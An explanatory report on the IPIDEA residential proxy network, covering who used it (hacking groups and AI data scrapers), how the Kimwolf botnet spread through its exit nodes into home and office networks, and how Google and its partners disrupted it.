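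Cutting off Tier One indirectly disrupts Tier Two. A device that already has a list of Tier Two addresses may keep working for a while, but when the app restarts, it needs a new list from Tier One. If it can't get one, it can't connect to Tier Two, so fewer and fewer devices reach the Tier Two servers even though those servers are still running.

The code on the devices is the hardest part of the network to remove. Taking down a domain does not delete an app from a phone, and Play Protect can remove apps only from certified Android devices, not from Windows computers, LG televisions or off-brand television boxes. If the operators recover a domain that the code uses, or have another way to send it instructions, those devices can start relaying traffic again without their owners doing anything.

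Lumen reports that IPIDEA lost many of its storefronts and a good deal of its traffic in the takedown. IPinfo, which sells data about IP addresses, understates this damage when it writes in *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* that the takedown "removed one storefront" and left the infrastructure standing. But a Lumen engineer told CyberScoop that around five million devices were still contacting IPIDEA's control servers after the domains went down. By mid-May the operators had moved most of their devices to new servers, which they could do only because the code was still on those devices to take instructions.

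## Who used the network: attackers, scrapers and AI data collectors

Researchers know far more about IPIDEA's criminal customers than about its lawful ones. Google counted the hacking groups that used the network in one week, but no one has published a similar count of the businesses that used it to check prices or collect text for AI. The evidence about those businesses therefore comes mostly from IPIDEA's advertising and from people who track the proxy trade.

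### The 550 groups

In one week of January 2026, GTIG saw more than 550 hacking groups using IPIDEA exit nodes, including some from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, according to a passage that Help Net Security quotes. The passage does not give a figure for each country.

Some of the activity involved access to victims' "SaaS environments", meaning rented online software such as email or file storage. Some involved systems on victims' own premises, and some was password spraying.

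Home connections also help an attacker who already has the right password. If someone logs in to a Lyon accountant's email from a server abroad, the email service may ask for a second proof of identity, but a login from a home in Lyon looks like the accountant's own. IPIDEA let customers keep one address for 30 minutes, which is long enough to search a mailbox.

GTIG also saw groups that run information operations, which are covert campaigns to influence public opinion. The reports of its findings don't explain how these groups used IPIDEA, but the groups probably wanted to make fake accounts harder to detect. A social network can quickly spot a hundred fake accounts that log in from one address, but accounts that each use a different home connection look more like separate people.

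iTnews reported that Google accused IPIDEA of running a network used by "state-sponsored hackers". Some of the 550 groups probably were state-sponsored, since GTIG saw espionage groups among them. But 550 is not a count of government hackers, because a group "from Russia" can also be a gang of fraudsters.

The figure may not be an exact count of separate organisations either. Analysts usually define a group by the tools, servers and habits that link a set of incidents, often without knowing who the people are. Sometimes they later find that two groups were the same people. In July, Google published a similar figure for NetNut, 316 "threat clusters" in one week, and that term better describes what analysts count.

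### What a matching address shows

A count like this generally comes from comparing the IP addresses attackers used in known incidents with the addresses a proxy network's traffic exits from. Researchers can collect the exit addresses by buying access to the network, visiting their own web server through it thousands of times and recording the address that appears each time.

If an address is on both lists, an attacker used a connection that IPIDEA was also selling. The attacker may not have been IPIDEA's customer, though, because another provider could have been renting out the same device. IPinfo told iTNews that 46% of the addresses on residential proxy networks appear in more than one provider's pool. The attacker could also have hacked the device directly.

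The risk of a false match grows with the number of addresses a group uses. Suppose that one in five of a rival provider's addresses is also in IPIDEA's pool, and a group that has never dealt with IPIDEA uses twenty of the rival's addresses, picked at random. The chance that none of them is in IPIDEA's pool is 0.8^20, or about 1%, so the group has about a 99% chance of using at least one address on the IPIDEA list. Requiring many matches would mostly solve this problem, but the published passage doesn't give a threshold.

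Some of this overlap still supports Google's case. If the rival was reselling IPIDEA's network, the attack did pass through IPIDEA's servers, and the only mistake would be about which company the attacker paid. The count is wrong when two unrelated proxy programs run on the same device or in the same home.

GTIG acknowledged the problem, and other trackers have had similar trouble. In October 2025 Krebs on Security published Spur's estimates of the size of the largest proxy networks, then replaced them a few days later because the figures had mixed home devices with another type of proxy. Bright Data, which topped the list, said outsiders had often mislabelled addresses as its own. Synthient's Ben Brundage said some providers try to confuse the systems that scan for their addresses.

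Still, the main conclusion would change only if the count were many times too high. Even if two-thirds of the groups had rented from another provider, more than 180 would have used IPIDEA in a single week.

### The password-guessing attacks of 2024

Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence team of the network equipment maker Cisco, had connected IPIDEA with attacks well before Google acted. It reported a worldwide rise in brute-force attacks since at least 18 March 2024. In these attacks, someone tries one username and password after another until a pair works.

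The attackers mostly targeted systems that let staff connect to an employer's network from outside. The targets included VPN products from Cisco, Check Point, Fortinet and SonicWall, as well as website login pages and SSH, a standard way to control a server remotely. The attackers tried both generic usernames and real usernames from particular organisations. Cisco Talos saw no focus on any region or industry.

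Even failed login attempts could do damage. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so an attacker's wrong guesses can lock out the real user. Enough attempts at once can overload the login service for everyone.

Cisco Talos said that the attacks came from addresses commonly associated with proxy and anonymity services. It named seven of these services, including IPIDEA, VPN Gate and Tor, a free network that hides its users' locations. Talos did not rank the services or say how much of the traffic came through each, so the list doesn't show IPIDEA's share of the attacks.

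This evidence has the same weakness as GTIG's, because other providers might also have been selling the addresses "associated with" IPIDEA. But two companies, using their own records almost two years apart, both found attackers on IPIDEA's addresses, which makes it hard to dismiss the January week as a fluke.

The variety of services on the list also suggests that these attackers didn't depend on IPIDEA. They used both free and paid services, and could probably have replaced any of them. Cisco Talos added the addresses it knew to its blocklist but warned that the attackers' addresses were likely to change.

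### Was the network "overwhelmingly misused"?

CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network* quotes Charley Snyder, a senior manager at GTIG, as saying that residential proxies are "overwhelmingly misused by bad actors" and that malicious use fuels "the vast majority" of the industry's growth. In a short public statement, Google described IPIDEA entirely in terms of crime and mentioned no lawful customers.

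Does "overwhelmingly" mean most of the customers, most of the traffic or most of the harm? These could give very different answers.

A small number of companies copying websites could use far more of the network's traffic than hundreds of hacking groups. A login attempt might use ten kilobytes of data and a web page with its pictures two megabytes, so a million password guesses would use roughly 10 gigabytes and a million web pages roughly 2,000. A scraper that skips the pictures uses much less. Measured by traffic, IPIDEA might have been mainly a scraping service, even if most of the harm it did came from crime.

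The answer also depends on whether scraping itself is misuse. IPIDEA advertised "public web scraping" as an ordinary business purpose, while Help Net Security lists data scraping with ticket scalping and phishing among the things that "fraudsters and other criminals" do with residential proxies. Neither label fits every case. Most people would accept a shop checking a rival's prices once a day, but a company that copies a whole library catalogue after the library has blocked it is harder to defend.

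Snyder did not say in these remarks whether his claim about growth included scraping. If it did, it fits fairly well with other researchers' view that demand for AI data is driving the trade. If he meant only hacking and fraud, the two accounts conflict, and Google's count of hacking groups can't show which is right.

Google also has a stake in how people classify scraping. At the time of the takedown, it was suing a company called SerpApi for copying its search results. This is a reason to want figures that support the word "overwhelmingly", but Google has published only the number of groups. Google's stake gives no reason to doubt that count of 550, because GTIG identified the groups from their attacks.

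### IPIDEA's controls and admissions

IPIDEA's main defence was that people can abuse any open network and that it had taken precautions. It pointed to its identity checks, its logs and its blocklist of 3.4 million domains in sensitive areas such as finance and government.

A blocklist like this can stop some fraud. If it includes a bank's domain, the proxy service's customers can't open the bank's login page through the proxy, which makes stolen banking passwords harder to use.

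The blocklist would do much less against the attacks that GTIG and Cisco Talos described. Staff at thousands of organisations sign in to cloud email through the same few domains, which belong to the email provider. IPIDEA could block a ministry's website, but attackers could still reach its mailboxes unless IPIDEA also blocked the provider's login page for every customer. Attackers can also often reach a company VPN by its IP address, so there may be no domain name to block, and most companies aren't in the blocked categories anyway.

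The logs would help only after an attack, and only if IPIDEA handed them over. If the attacker had bought access through a reseller, the logs would probably show the reseller's account. IPIDEA said its retention periods complied with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Its retention rules mainly limit how long companies can keep personal data, so a provider could comply and still delete its records before an investigator asked for them.

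IPIDEA also said it had an automated system to prevent abuse. But the example it gave was its quick response after an outside company, Synthient, warned it in late December 2025 about Kimwolf, a botnet of some two million devices that was using its network.

Some other proxy companies have stricter rules. Spur, which often criticizes the industry, acknowledges that Bright Data and Oxylabs require video calls with all customers and strictly block resale, Krebs on Security reported. A video call takes an attacker time and reveals a face, though it won't stop a determined liar. IPIDEA, by contrast, sought resellers. According to Brundage, it was "incredibly" aggressive in offering other proxy providers cheap bulk prices. Some resellers applied IPIDEA's identity checks loosely, so each new reseller was another possible gap in screening.

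IPIDEA's admission, reported by The Hacker News, that it promoted itself on hacker forums is more damaging. Three months before the takedown, Brundage had described the network's resellers advertising on "sketchy hacker forums to reach more people". A company may attract criminals unintentionally if its product is cheap and useful to them, but it is unlikely to advertise on a hacker forum by accident, though some of the forum's readers will be researchers or hobbyists.

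One of the brand names, 922 S5 Proxy, also suggests that the network attracted criminals. Krebs on Security treats it as a reference to 911 S5, a proxy service that was very popular from 2015 until it shut down in 2022. In May 2024 the US Justice Department arrested its alleged operator, Yunhe Wang, and said that criminals had used the service to steal billions of dollars from banks, card issuers and federal lending programmes. 911 S5 customers looking for a replacement would have found a brand called 922 S5 easily. This evidence is only suggestive, because 911 S5 had many users and they can't all have been thieves.

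None of this proves that IPIDEA set out to serve criminals. More likely, it wanted as many customers as possible and didn't look closely at who they were. Its controls might have made a real difference if they had applied to every customer.

### Why AI developers want home addresses

IPIDEA also advertised its network for collecting AI data. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. Finished chatbots may also look up recent pages to answer questions, and an AI agent may visit dozens of sites to carry out one task for its user.

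Many websites don't want visits from AI data collectors, because the visits cost money to serve and a reader who gets the answer from a chatbot may never see the site's advertisements. iTNews reports that blocks on data-centre addresses have pushed some AI companies towards residential proxies.

Krebs on Security's *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (2026) quotes the security firm Include Security as saying that "the modern web isn't scrapeable from a datacenter". That is an exaggeration, since plenty of sites still admit any visitor, but it is nearly true of the sites that scrapers most want and that can afford good defences.

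Spur's co-founder Riley Kilmer told Krebs on Security that scrapers for language models often turn to residential proxies when a site has restricted access, for example by putting everything behind a login or requiring an app. The scraper still needs accounts to get past a login, but accounts that seem to belong to people in different homes are less likely to look automated. Kilmer said scrapers also use the proxies when the data is too expensive to buy.

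Cloudflare doubts that the method works as well as its sellers claim. A spokesperson told iTNews that the company can tell bots from people by many signs besides the IP address, such as how a visitor moves through a site. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells bot detection. It also sees traffic to a very large number of websites, unlike a university library running its own server. Kilmer called the traffic "really difficult to block". Both could be right, with smaller sites finding the traffic hardest to block.

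### How much of the growth comes from AI

In October 2025 Kilmer said all the top proxy services had grown substantially in six months, and that Spur had seen 250 million different residential proxy addresses (not devices) in 90 days. Bright Data and Oxylabs disputed the growth that Spur's figures implied for them. These figures cover the number of addresses on sale and don't show who was buying them.

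Brundage told iTNews that AI "definitely seems to be driving demand for residential proxies". But he also said that prices had been falling, largely because of networks that rely on botnets, such as IPIDEA. Falling prices suggest that supply was growing faster than demand, as operators enrolled millions of devices whose owners they did not have to pay. So not all of the growth in proxies is evidence of AI demand, though lower prices must have made large scraping jobs more attractive.

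By June 2026 many of the largest residential proxy providers had begun marketing themselves as suppliers to AI companies, according to Krebs on Security. They would have had a motive to do this even if AI were a small part of their sales, because "training data" sounds better to an investor or a judge than ticket scalping. Kilmer said AI had given the business a "veneer of legitimacy".

Investors seem to believe in the demand. Amir (2026), in *Five of the web's biggest data-scraping brands*, reports that five scraping brands have come together in a $3.6 billion group called Source, which says that AI agents have quadrupled demand. Source is describing its own market, but if its claim holds up, agents that fetch pages for users may now matter more to the trade than the collection of training data, which was the main concern a year earlier.

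Websites that receive this traffic have also measured it. The Confederation of Open Access Repositories, whose members run free archives of research, surveyed repositories in 2025. More than 90% of respondents reported aggressive bots, which usually visited more than once a week and often caused slowdowns or outages. Repositories with a bot problem may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

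LibreNews found that some open-source software projects got as much as 97% of their traffic from AI companies' bots. This is strong evidence that AI companies want a lot of data, but it only weakly supports the claim that they use residential proxies. If a project can tell that a bot belongs to an AI company, the bot probably identified itself or came from an address the company is known to use. A bot hidden behind a home connection would be much harder to count.

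The clearest measurement of disguised scraping concerns a network other than IPIDEA. In May 2026 the security firm Qurium investigated scraping that had disrupted organisations whose websites it hosts. The requests were spread evenly across more than 1.4 million addresses. If each address had requested only ten pages, the scraper would have collected more than 14 million pages without any single address standing out. The investigation led Qurium to domains that controlled Popa, the botnet that researchers have linked to NetNut. Krebs on Security's account doesn't identify who the scraper was working for or say that the data was for AI.

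Brundage found a similar link between a botnet and the scraping trade. One proxy seller advertised cheap, plentiful bandwidth to scraping companies, and its addresses exactly matched those he had already traced to Aisuru, a botnet of hacked routers and cameras. This is good evidence that botnet operators see scrapers as customers, but it doesn't show which scrapers bought the service.

### Which AI companies bought access

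Neither iTNews nor Krebs on Security names an AI company that bought access to IPIDEA. IPIDEA very likely had such customers, but this is an inference based on its advertising to them and on its low prices and constantly changing addresses, which suited them.

Direct proof is hard to find because web data can pass through several companies. An AI developer may buy text from a data supplier, which hires a scraping service, which rents addresses from a proxy reseller, which gets them from IPIDEA. Each company knows its own supplier but may know nothing about the companies further down the chain. A developer could truthfully deny ever buying a residential proxy and still have trained a model on pages collected through someone's television box.

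iTNews gives an example of a supplier in the middle of such a chain. Olostep, an American company, sells web crawling to AI companies for between $9 and $399 a month. It also offers app developers an SDK called Mellowtel, which turns their users' connections into proxies. Olostep thus has both the home connections and a service aimed at AI developers, but the article names none of its customers.

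The AI search company Perplexity told iTNews in 2025 that it used neither Olostep nor Mellowtel. This denial does not rule out that Perplexity's suppliers used other proxies. That same year, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its bots to get around websites' blocks, which Perplexity also denied.

On 22 October 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Oxylabs, SerpApi, Perplexity and others, in a case that may produce better evidence. Reddit says that the scrapers, unable to copy its site directly, took its users' posts from Google's search results, hiding their locations and disguising their programs as ordinary people. It also alleges that SerpApi then sold this material to Perplexity for training AI models, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*.

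If Reddit proves this, it will have shown that an AI company bought scraped data from a supplier that disguised its traffic, though that supplier was not IPIDEA. A federal judge in Manhattan has largely refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge generally assumes the claims are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would be illegal, so the ruling doesn't mean the scraping happened as Reddit describes. Oxylabs says no company should own public data, and suggested that Reddit might simply want to sell the same data at an inflated price.

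The case relies on a part of US copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects that Reddit's users, not Reddit, own the copyright in their posts, and that SerpApi was scraping Google. These are serious objections. If a website can use this law to protect text it doesn't own, it gains considerable control over material that anyone can read for free.

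In December 2025, a month before the IPIDEA takedown, Google sued SerpApi, accusing it of getting past Google's defences to copy and resell search results. A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile it. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reports that Google had not plausibly alleged that its anti-scraping system had the authority of those who owned the copyright in the content shown in the results.

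## How the proxy network exposed home networks to attack

An exit node can get its owner blamed for a stranger's traffic, and because it sits inside the home network, it may also let a proxy customer reach the household's other devices. In late 2025, the operators of the Kimwolf botnet did this through IPIDEA on a huge scale, building the botnet up to about two million devices.

### What an exit node can reach

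Many device manufacturers rely on the home router to block connections that start outside the home network. A cheap digital photo frame, for example, may have no password because its makers assumed that only people in the house could reach it.

An exit node is a device, such as a phone, on a home network. If a proxy customer requests an address on that network instead of a website, and the proxy service doesn't block the request, the exit node will connect to the device at that address, such as a television box. Because the request reaches the television box from a phone on the same Wi-Fi, it looks like local traffic.

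Most proxy companies know about this problem and block requests for the addresses that home networks use internally. If the block fails, every household on the proxy network is exposed at once. Google warned of the same risk with NetNut in July 2026, saying that attackers can reach other private devices on an exit node's home network.

Researchers at the University of Sherbrooke in Canada warned of this danger in 2022. They found that customers of 911 S5, a now-defunct proxy service, could explore the local network around an infected device and tamper with its router. Someone who controls a router's settings can send the household's browsers to fake websites. According to Krebs on Security, Ben Brundage of Synthient and Riley Kilmer of Spur believe that IPIDEA is a reincarnation of 911 S5. If they are right, IPIDEA's operators had more reason than most to know about the 2022 warning.

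A visitor's phone can be enough to expose a household. In an example from Krebs on Security, a friend comes to stay and joins the Wi-Fi with a phone that has a proxy SDK hidden in an app. An attacker uses the phone to look for weak devices on the home network and infects a digital photo frame and a TV box, which stay infected after the friend leaves.

A few days is more than enough time for these infections. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, the January 2026 report that made the weakness public, estimated that Kimwolf's operators would find and infect a vulnerable device within minutes of its joining the proxy pool. Many routers offer a guest network, which stops visitors' phones from contacting the household's own devices. It would have prevented the infections in this example, but it doesn't help if a television box is itself the exit node.

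### How Kimwolf grew

Brundage found that Kimwolf's operators had worked out how to get past the proxy companies' restrictions. The operators could then send commands to an exit node, or to Android devices near it, and install their malware.

This worked because many of the devices had no protection of their own. Their manufacturers had left a factory maintenance feature switched on, and it accepted commands from anyone who could reach the device. Synthient found that 67% of the exposed Android devices it examined in IPIDEA's pool required no authentication, though that figure is probably a poor guide to ordinary phones. Synthient also counted about six million vulnerable addresses, though the number of devices may differ.

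About two-thirds of the infected devices were unofficial Android television boxes. Synthient bought several of the most common models and found that they arrived with proxy software already running. This software earned money from the box's internet connection, but it also gave Kimwolf's operators a way in. Digital photo frames were another common target, and the US Justice Department also mentions web cameras. The largest concentrations of infected devices were in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, and there were also many in Russia and the United States.

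Other botnet operators had not been able to reach these devices, which Chris Formosa of Lumen described to CyberScoop as "an untapped population of bots". Kimwolf had about 800,000 devices by mid-October 2025, according to Lumen's figures in Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*. In early December, Brundage said Kimwolf had almost doubled in size in a week through IPIDEA's pool alone.

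He also watched the botnet recover from an attempt to shut down its control servers. It went from almost nothing to two million infected systems in a couple of days. As long as the operators could get in through IPIDEA's network, they could lose nearly all their infected devices and quickly reinfect them.

Synthient saw about 12 million Kimwolf IP addresses a week but estimated that they represented just over two million devices. The Chinese security company XLab estimated that there were at least 1.8 million. XLab saw 2.7 million addresses but warned against counting each as a separate device. It also noted that many television boxes are off at night, so they can't all be counted at any one time. VPNCentral's *Mirai-based botnets are getting bigger, faster, and more useful to cybercriminals* cites a Cloudflare estimate of one to four million devices for Kimwolf and the related Aisuru botnet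 combined. A figure of about two million for Kimwolf is consistent with all of these estimates, but it could be wrong by several hundred thousand.

### Kimwolf and Aisuru

Aisuru, the older botnet, infected Linux devices such as routers and cameras, whereas Kimwolf infects Android devices. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the two have separate codebases but the same operators, who moved to Android television boxes around August 2025.

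Researchers did not agree at first on whether the same people ran the Kimwolf and Aisuru botnets. On 2 January 2026, Krebs on Security wrote that a different group seemed to run Aisuru, and that the site had probably attributed some of Kimwolf's early activity to Aisuru by mistake. Six days later, it reported XLab's evidence that the same group ran both. XLab had seen shared changes in the two botnets' code, and on 8 December 2025 it found a single internet address distributing both. Lumen also believes that some of the same people ran them.

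The shared address is fairly strong evidence that the two botnets were one operation, although criminals do sometimes rent the same server. Aisuru may also have changed hands. A Brazilian man known as "Forky", who admitted helping to market Aisuru when it began in late 2024, told Krebs on Security that rivals had taken it over before the record attacks of late 2025. He had an obvious reason to distance himself from those attacks. But if his account is true, the two botnets could have been one operation in December 2025 even though someone else was running Aisuru a year earlier.

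### What the operators did with the devices

Kimwolf's operators made money from DDoS attacks and from selling access to infected devices' internet connections. The Justice Department linked the botnet to attacks of nearly 30 terabits per second, then a record. Two million devices could produce that much traffic if each sent 15 megabits per second, a rate many home connections support. Prosecutors allege that Kimwolf issued more than 25,000 attack commands and that some victims lost over $1 million, Krebs on Security reported in May 2026. The attacks also hit internet addresses belonging to the US Department of Defense.

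For several weeks in autumn 2025, infected devices looked up the Kimwolf botnet's control servers so often that its domains rose above Google.com in Cloudflare's ranking of the most requested domains.

The operators also sold proxy access, for as little as $1,400 a month for unlimited use. Synthient saw several larger proxy providers mixing Kimwolf's devices into their own pools. In December it also saw the operators installing Byteconnect, an SDK from the proxy company Plainproxies, on hacked devices. When Synthient connected to Byteconnect's network as a device would, it received a large number of attempts to log in to email servers and popular websites with stolen passwords. Plainproxies did not reply to Synthient or to Krebs on Security.

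A television box might leave the factory with one company's proxy software, join the Kimwolf botnet because of that software, and then relay traffic for another proxy company as well. Its owner would not notice, because the box would still play films.

### The report to IPIDEA and the fix

Synthient's decoy devices recorded a rise in suspicious requests from IPIDEA's network on 12 November 2025. On 1 December, Synthient confirmed the attack by capturing Kimwolf's malware as it arrived by this route. Brundage then had to decide when to publish, because only a few criminals seemed to know about the weakness and others could learn of it from his report before the proxy companies had fixed it.

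On 17 December Brundage privately warned 11 proxy providers, many of them IPIDEA resellers. IPIDEA later said it received the report in "late December". On 25 December Brundage shared a reply from an IPIDEA security officer who gave his name only as Byron. He said that the proxy service was designed to keep customers out of local networks, but that an old module for testing and debugging had not fully inherited the restrictions. He said IPIDEA had taken the module offline and added further blocks.

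Synthient puts the successful fix slightly later, on 28 December, and captured more attack code in the days between. Brundage went public on 2 January and said that IPIDEA appeared to have fixed the weaknesses he had found. Synthient's report praises the speed of the fix, which came eleven days after the warning.

The explanation about a test module is harder to judge from outside. Forgotten test code often causes security failures, but Spur checked Brundage's findings and confirmed that IPIDEA and all its affiliated resellers had allowed full, unfiltered access to local networks. If a single old module was at fault, paying customers across the whole business had access to it.

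IPIDEA also had a good chance of noticing the problem on its own. Kimwolf's operators scanned proxy networks almost around the clock, and Synthient often found that the domain they used was requested more than any other. Either IPIDEA's automated abuse system didn't check for this kind of traffic or nobody acted on its results.

Other companies had related weaknesses. Synthient found that all 11 providers were affected to some degree, and that many allowed access to local devices. Oxylabs, one of the recipients, changed its service and said it had found no sign that Kimwolf had used it. Brundage never saw Kimwolf's operators target any provider except IPIDEA, though Synthient says it can't list every provider they targeted. Synthient thinks they preferred IPIDEA because it had the loosest restrictions.

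### Company and government networks

People take phones to work, and some offices have a cheap television box in a meeting room. If one of these devices is an exit node, it can expose the employer's internal systems, just as an exit node at home can expose a family's photo frame.

The network security company Infoblox found in *Kimwolf Howls from Inside the Enterprise* that nearly 25% of the customers of one of its services had looked up a Kimwolf domain at least once. These customers included schools, healthcare providers, banks and government bodies.

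This doesn't mean that Kimwolf had infected a quarter of them. Infoblox told Krebs on Security that a lookup shows that someone used a device to scan the local network, and that the scan would fail if it found nothing vulnerable. The figure also counts organisations rather than devices, so a company with 50,000 staff is included even if the lookup came from one employee's phone.

Synthient found at least 33,000 affected addresses at universities and colleges and nearly 8,000 IPIDEA proxies in government networks in the United States and elsewhere. Many of the university addresses probably belonged to students' own devices. Spur looked at IPIDEA together with ten other services and found proxies in 298 government networks, 318 utility companies, 166 healthcare organisations and 141 banking and finance companies.

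Many of the government networks belonged to the US Department of Defense. Kilmer called this "kind of terrifying" but acknowledged that these organisations might isolate such devices from anything important. Krebs on Security described Kimwolf itself as surprisingly common in government and corporate networks. The published counts support only a narrower claim, that exit nodes were common there and that Kimwolf's operators had used many of them to probe the local networks. The counts don't show how many office devices the operators infected.

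The greater worry is probably that attackers could choose a target. An attacker who knew that a hospital had an exit node could request that connection and use it to try to reach other machines on the hospital's network, without first hacking the hospital.

### The takedown and the suspects

IPIDEA's fix closed Kimwolf's main route to new devices but left the malware on devices already infected. Lumen had started blocking traffic to the botnet's control servers in October, and within four months it had blocked more than 550 servers linked to Kimwolf and Aisuru. At first, the botnet's operators restored service within hours.

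Kimwolf's operators also looked for ways to control the botnet that nobody could shut down. In mid-December they began publishing their servers' addresses in records on the Ethereum blockchain, which no single company can delete. In February they experimented with I2P, a volunteer-run anonymity network that normally has 15,000 to 20,000 devices. Krebs on Security reported that tens of thousands of devices disrupted I2P by suddenly trying to join it. Unit 42 found a new version of Kimwolf on 3 February.

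On 19 March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany seized infrastructure belonging to the Kimwolf and Aisuru botnets and two rivals, JackSkid and Mossad. The four had infected more than three million devices, including hundreds of thousands in the United States, according to *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide* (Tsvetkova, 2026). The security company Bitsight was monitoring Aisuru at the time. Its *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* describes the operators rushing to recover, and reports that the botnet's new proxy software also finds its control servers through Ethereum.

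Krebs on Security reported that after Synthient's disclosure, several other botnets copied Kimwolf's way of spreading and competed for the same devices. JackSkid was among those that searched internal networks. Brundage had feared something like this when he delayed publication, though by then IPIDEA had closed the route that Kimwolf had used most.

Canadian police arrested Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa, on 20 May. US prosecutors accuse him of running Kimwolf under the name "Dort" and have charged him with one count of aiding and abetting computer intrusion, which carries up to ten years in prison. He also faces computer crime charges in Canada. Krebs on Security had named him in February, when he denied being Dort, according to The Record's *Canadian man arrested, charged for running KimWolf DDos botnet*.

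The criminal complaint also alleges that Butler ordered a swatting attack on Brundage, a false emergency call intended to send armed police to someone's home. Investigators say they connected Butler to the botnet through IP addresses, account details, payments and chat records. Unnamed sources told Krebs on Security that the other main suspect was a 15-year-old in Germany. In late November, Krebs on Security's index of Kimwolf stories listed nothing newer about either suspect, and it is unclear whether Canada has extradited Butler.

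### Did IPIDEA run botnets?

Accounts of the case tend not to distinguish clearly between three accusations: that IPIDEA ran botnets, that botnets contained its code, and that botnet operators abused its service.

There is almost no evidence that IPIDEA ran Kimwolf. Synthient, which studied the botnet, wrote that IPIDEA "has no involvement with the Kimwolf actors", and prosecutors have charged a man in Ottawa. Kimwolf's operators gave one of their malicious programs a name resembling ABC Proxy, an IPIDEA brand. Synthient believes they did this to make IPIDEA look responsible.

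The Hacker News reports Google as saying that IPIDEA's proxy apps also sent traffic to the devices they were on in order to compromise them. The report doesn't identify who was responsible for the traffic. The finding may suggest that IPIDEA was attacking its own exit nodes, but Kimwolf's attacks would have looked exactly the same, since its operators' commands reached each device through its proxy app. Krebs on Security also raised the possibility that Kimwolf's operators had direct access to BadBox 2.0, but that would link the two botnets to each other, not to IPIDEA's management.

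IPIDEA's denial does depend on what counts as a botnet, since much of its own network probably fits the usual definition.

It is much more likely that botnets contained IPIDEA's code. GTIG says the company's SDKs helped add devices to several of them, and Kilmer says the Superbox, a popular television box, turns its owner's connection into an IPIDEA proxy. But finding the code on an infected device doesn't show how it got there. On many television boxes, the proxy software was there first and gave Kimwolf a way in. Aisuru may have infected devices before they had the proxy software, since Krebs on Security reported in October 2025 that its administrators seemed to be moving from DDoS attacks to installing proxy programs, including IPIDEA's, on devices they had already hacked. An IPIDEA employee called this baseless and said the company had checked its records and found no connection with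 Aisuru.

The best-supported accusation is that botnet operators abused IPIDEA's service. Synthient captured the attacks, Spur confirmed the weakness they exploited, and IPIDEA acknowledged both the weakness and the Kimwolf botnet's use of its network.

IPIDEA's claim that it never profited from a botnet is harder to believe. Kimwolf's operators needed proxy access to send their commands. iTnews notes that IPIDEA offered free trials, but an operation of this size probably paid someone for access. If Aisuru's administrators were installing IPIDEA's software, the company was also selling connections from hacked devices. It may not have known, but it could probably have checked using the developer keys in its SDKs.

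## How Google and its partners disrupted the network

At the end of December 2025, IPIDEA blocked the route Kimwolf had used to enter home networks. A month later, Google acted against the proxy network, mainly through court action against its domains and Play Protect. Taking down a control domain could affect enrolled devices of any make, but it left IPIDEA's code on them. Play Protect removed the code, but only from some Android devices.

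### The domains

Google's legal action covered dozens of domains, according to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts IPIDEA* (2026). Some were control domains, which enrolled devices looked up to find a Tier One server, and others were storefronts, where IPIDEA sold proxy access or recruited app developers. The main site, ipidea.io, soon stopped working, and Dubois reported that Luna Proxy and ABC Proxy had also lost their websites.

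Losing a storefront costs the operators sales. GTIG's Charley Snyder told CyberScoop that the loss also wiped out what IPIDEA had invested in making its brands known. But the operators can put the same shop on a new domain and email the address to their customers. This can take as little as a day. On 19 May 2025, the US government seized two domains from LummaC2, an operation that sold password-stealing malware. The next day, according to the Justice Department (2025), the administrators told their users about three new domains, which the government seized a day later.

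A control domain is harder to replace because the operators can reach a television box only through domains it already knows. But Google had to disable all of those domains, because any that still worked could supply new addresses. CyberScoop reported that the January action took only some of the domains offline.

### What happens to a device that looks up a seized domain

When an SDK on a phone tries to contact a Tier One server, the phone first sends the server's domain name to a resolver, a lookup service that the internet provider usually runs. The resolver gets the names of the name servers that hold the domain's records from the registry, the organisation that keeps the master list for an ending such as .com. It then gets the IP address from one of those name servers. Whoever controls the registry's entry for the domain can therefore decide which server the phone contacts.

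If a defender disables the entry, the lookup fails and the SDK gets no instructions from that domain.

The defender can instead run a sinkhole, a server that replaces the operators' server. The lookup then succeeds and the phone connects, but the sinkhole sends it no Tier Two addresses, so the phone has no traffic to relay.

A sinkhole also reveals the IP address of every device that connects to it, which helps the defender estimate how many devices remain and lets internet providers warn their customers. If Google could also read the developer keys that IPIDEA's SDKs seem to send, it could find out which developers had enrolled the most devices.

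Reuters reported that Google had taken legal action to "seize" the control domains, which would make a sinkhole possible. The published accounts don't make clear whether Google ran one.

Seizing a domain can also harm innocent people. In 2014 Microsoft acted against two families of malware whose operators used No-IP, a service that gives home computers a fixed name even when their addresses change. A federal court in Nevada gave Microsoft control of 23 No-IP domains so it could send the malicious traffic to a sinkhole, as eWeek's *Microsoft Takes Down Bladabindi and Jenxcus Botnets* describes. Lawful users shared those domains, and some of their services stopped working too, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Takes Action Against Alleged Malware Creators, Distributors Through Seizure of No-IP.Com*. Seizing IPIDEA's control domains probably carried much less of this risk, because they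 existed to run its own network. The same was not true of its storefronts, which lawful customers also used.

### The court and the legal claims

Google says in a public statement that it "took them to court", and Uren writes that Google obtained court orders. Neither names the court, and the main news reports don't describe the legal claims. No complaint or order from the January action seems to be publicly available, so outsiders can't check exactly what Google alleged, what evidence the judge saw or which domains the order covered.

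Google's lawsuit over the BadBox 2.0 botnet, which GTIG says IPIDEA's SDKs helped to build, is the best guide to how such a case works. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York sets out two claims. One was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and the other under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law against organised crime that also lets a business sue if a criminal enterprise has harmed it.

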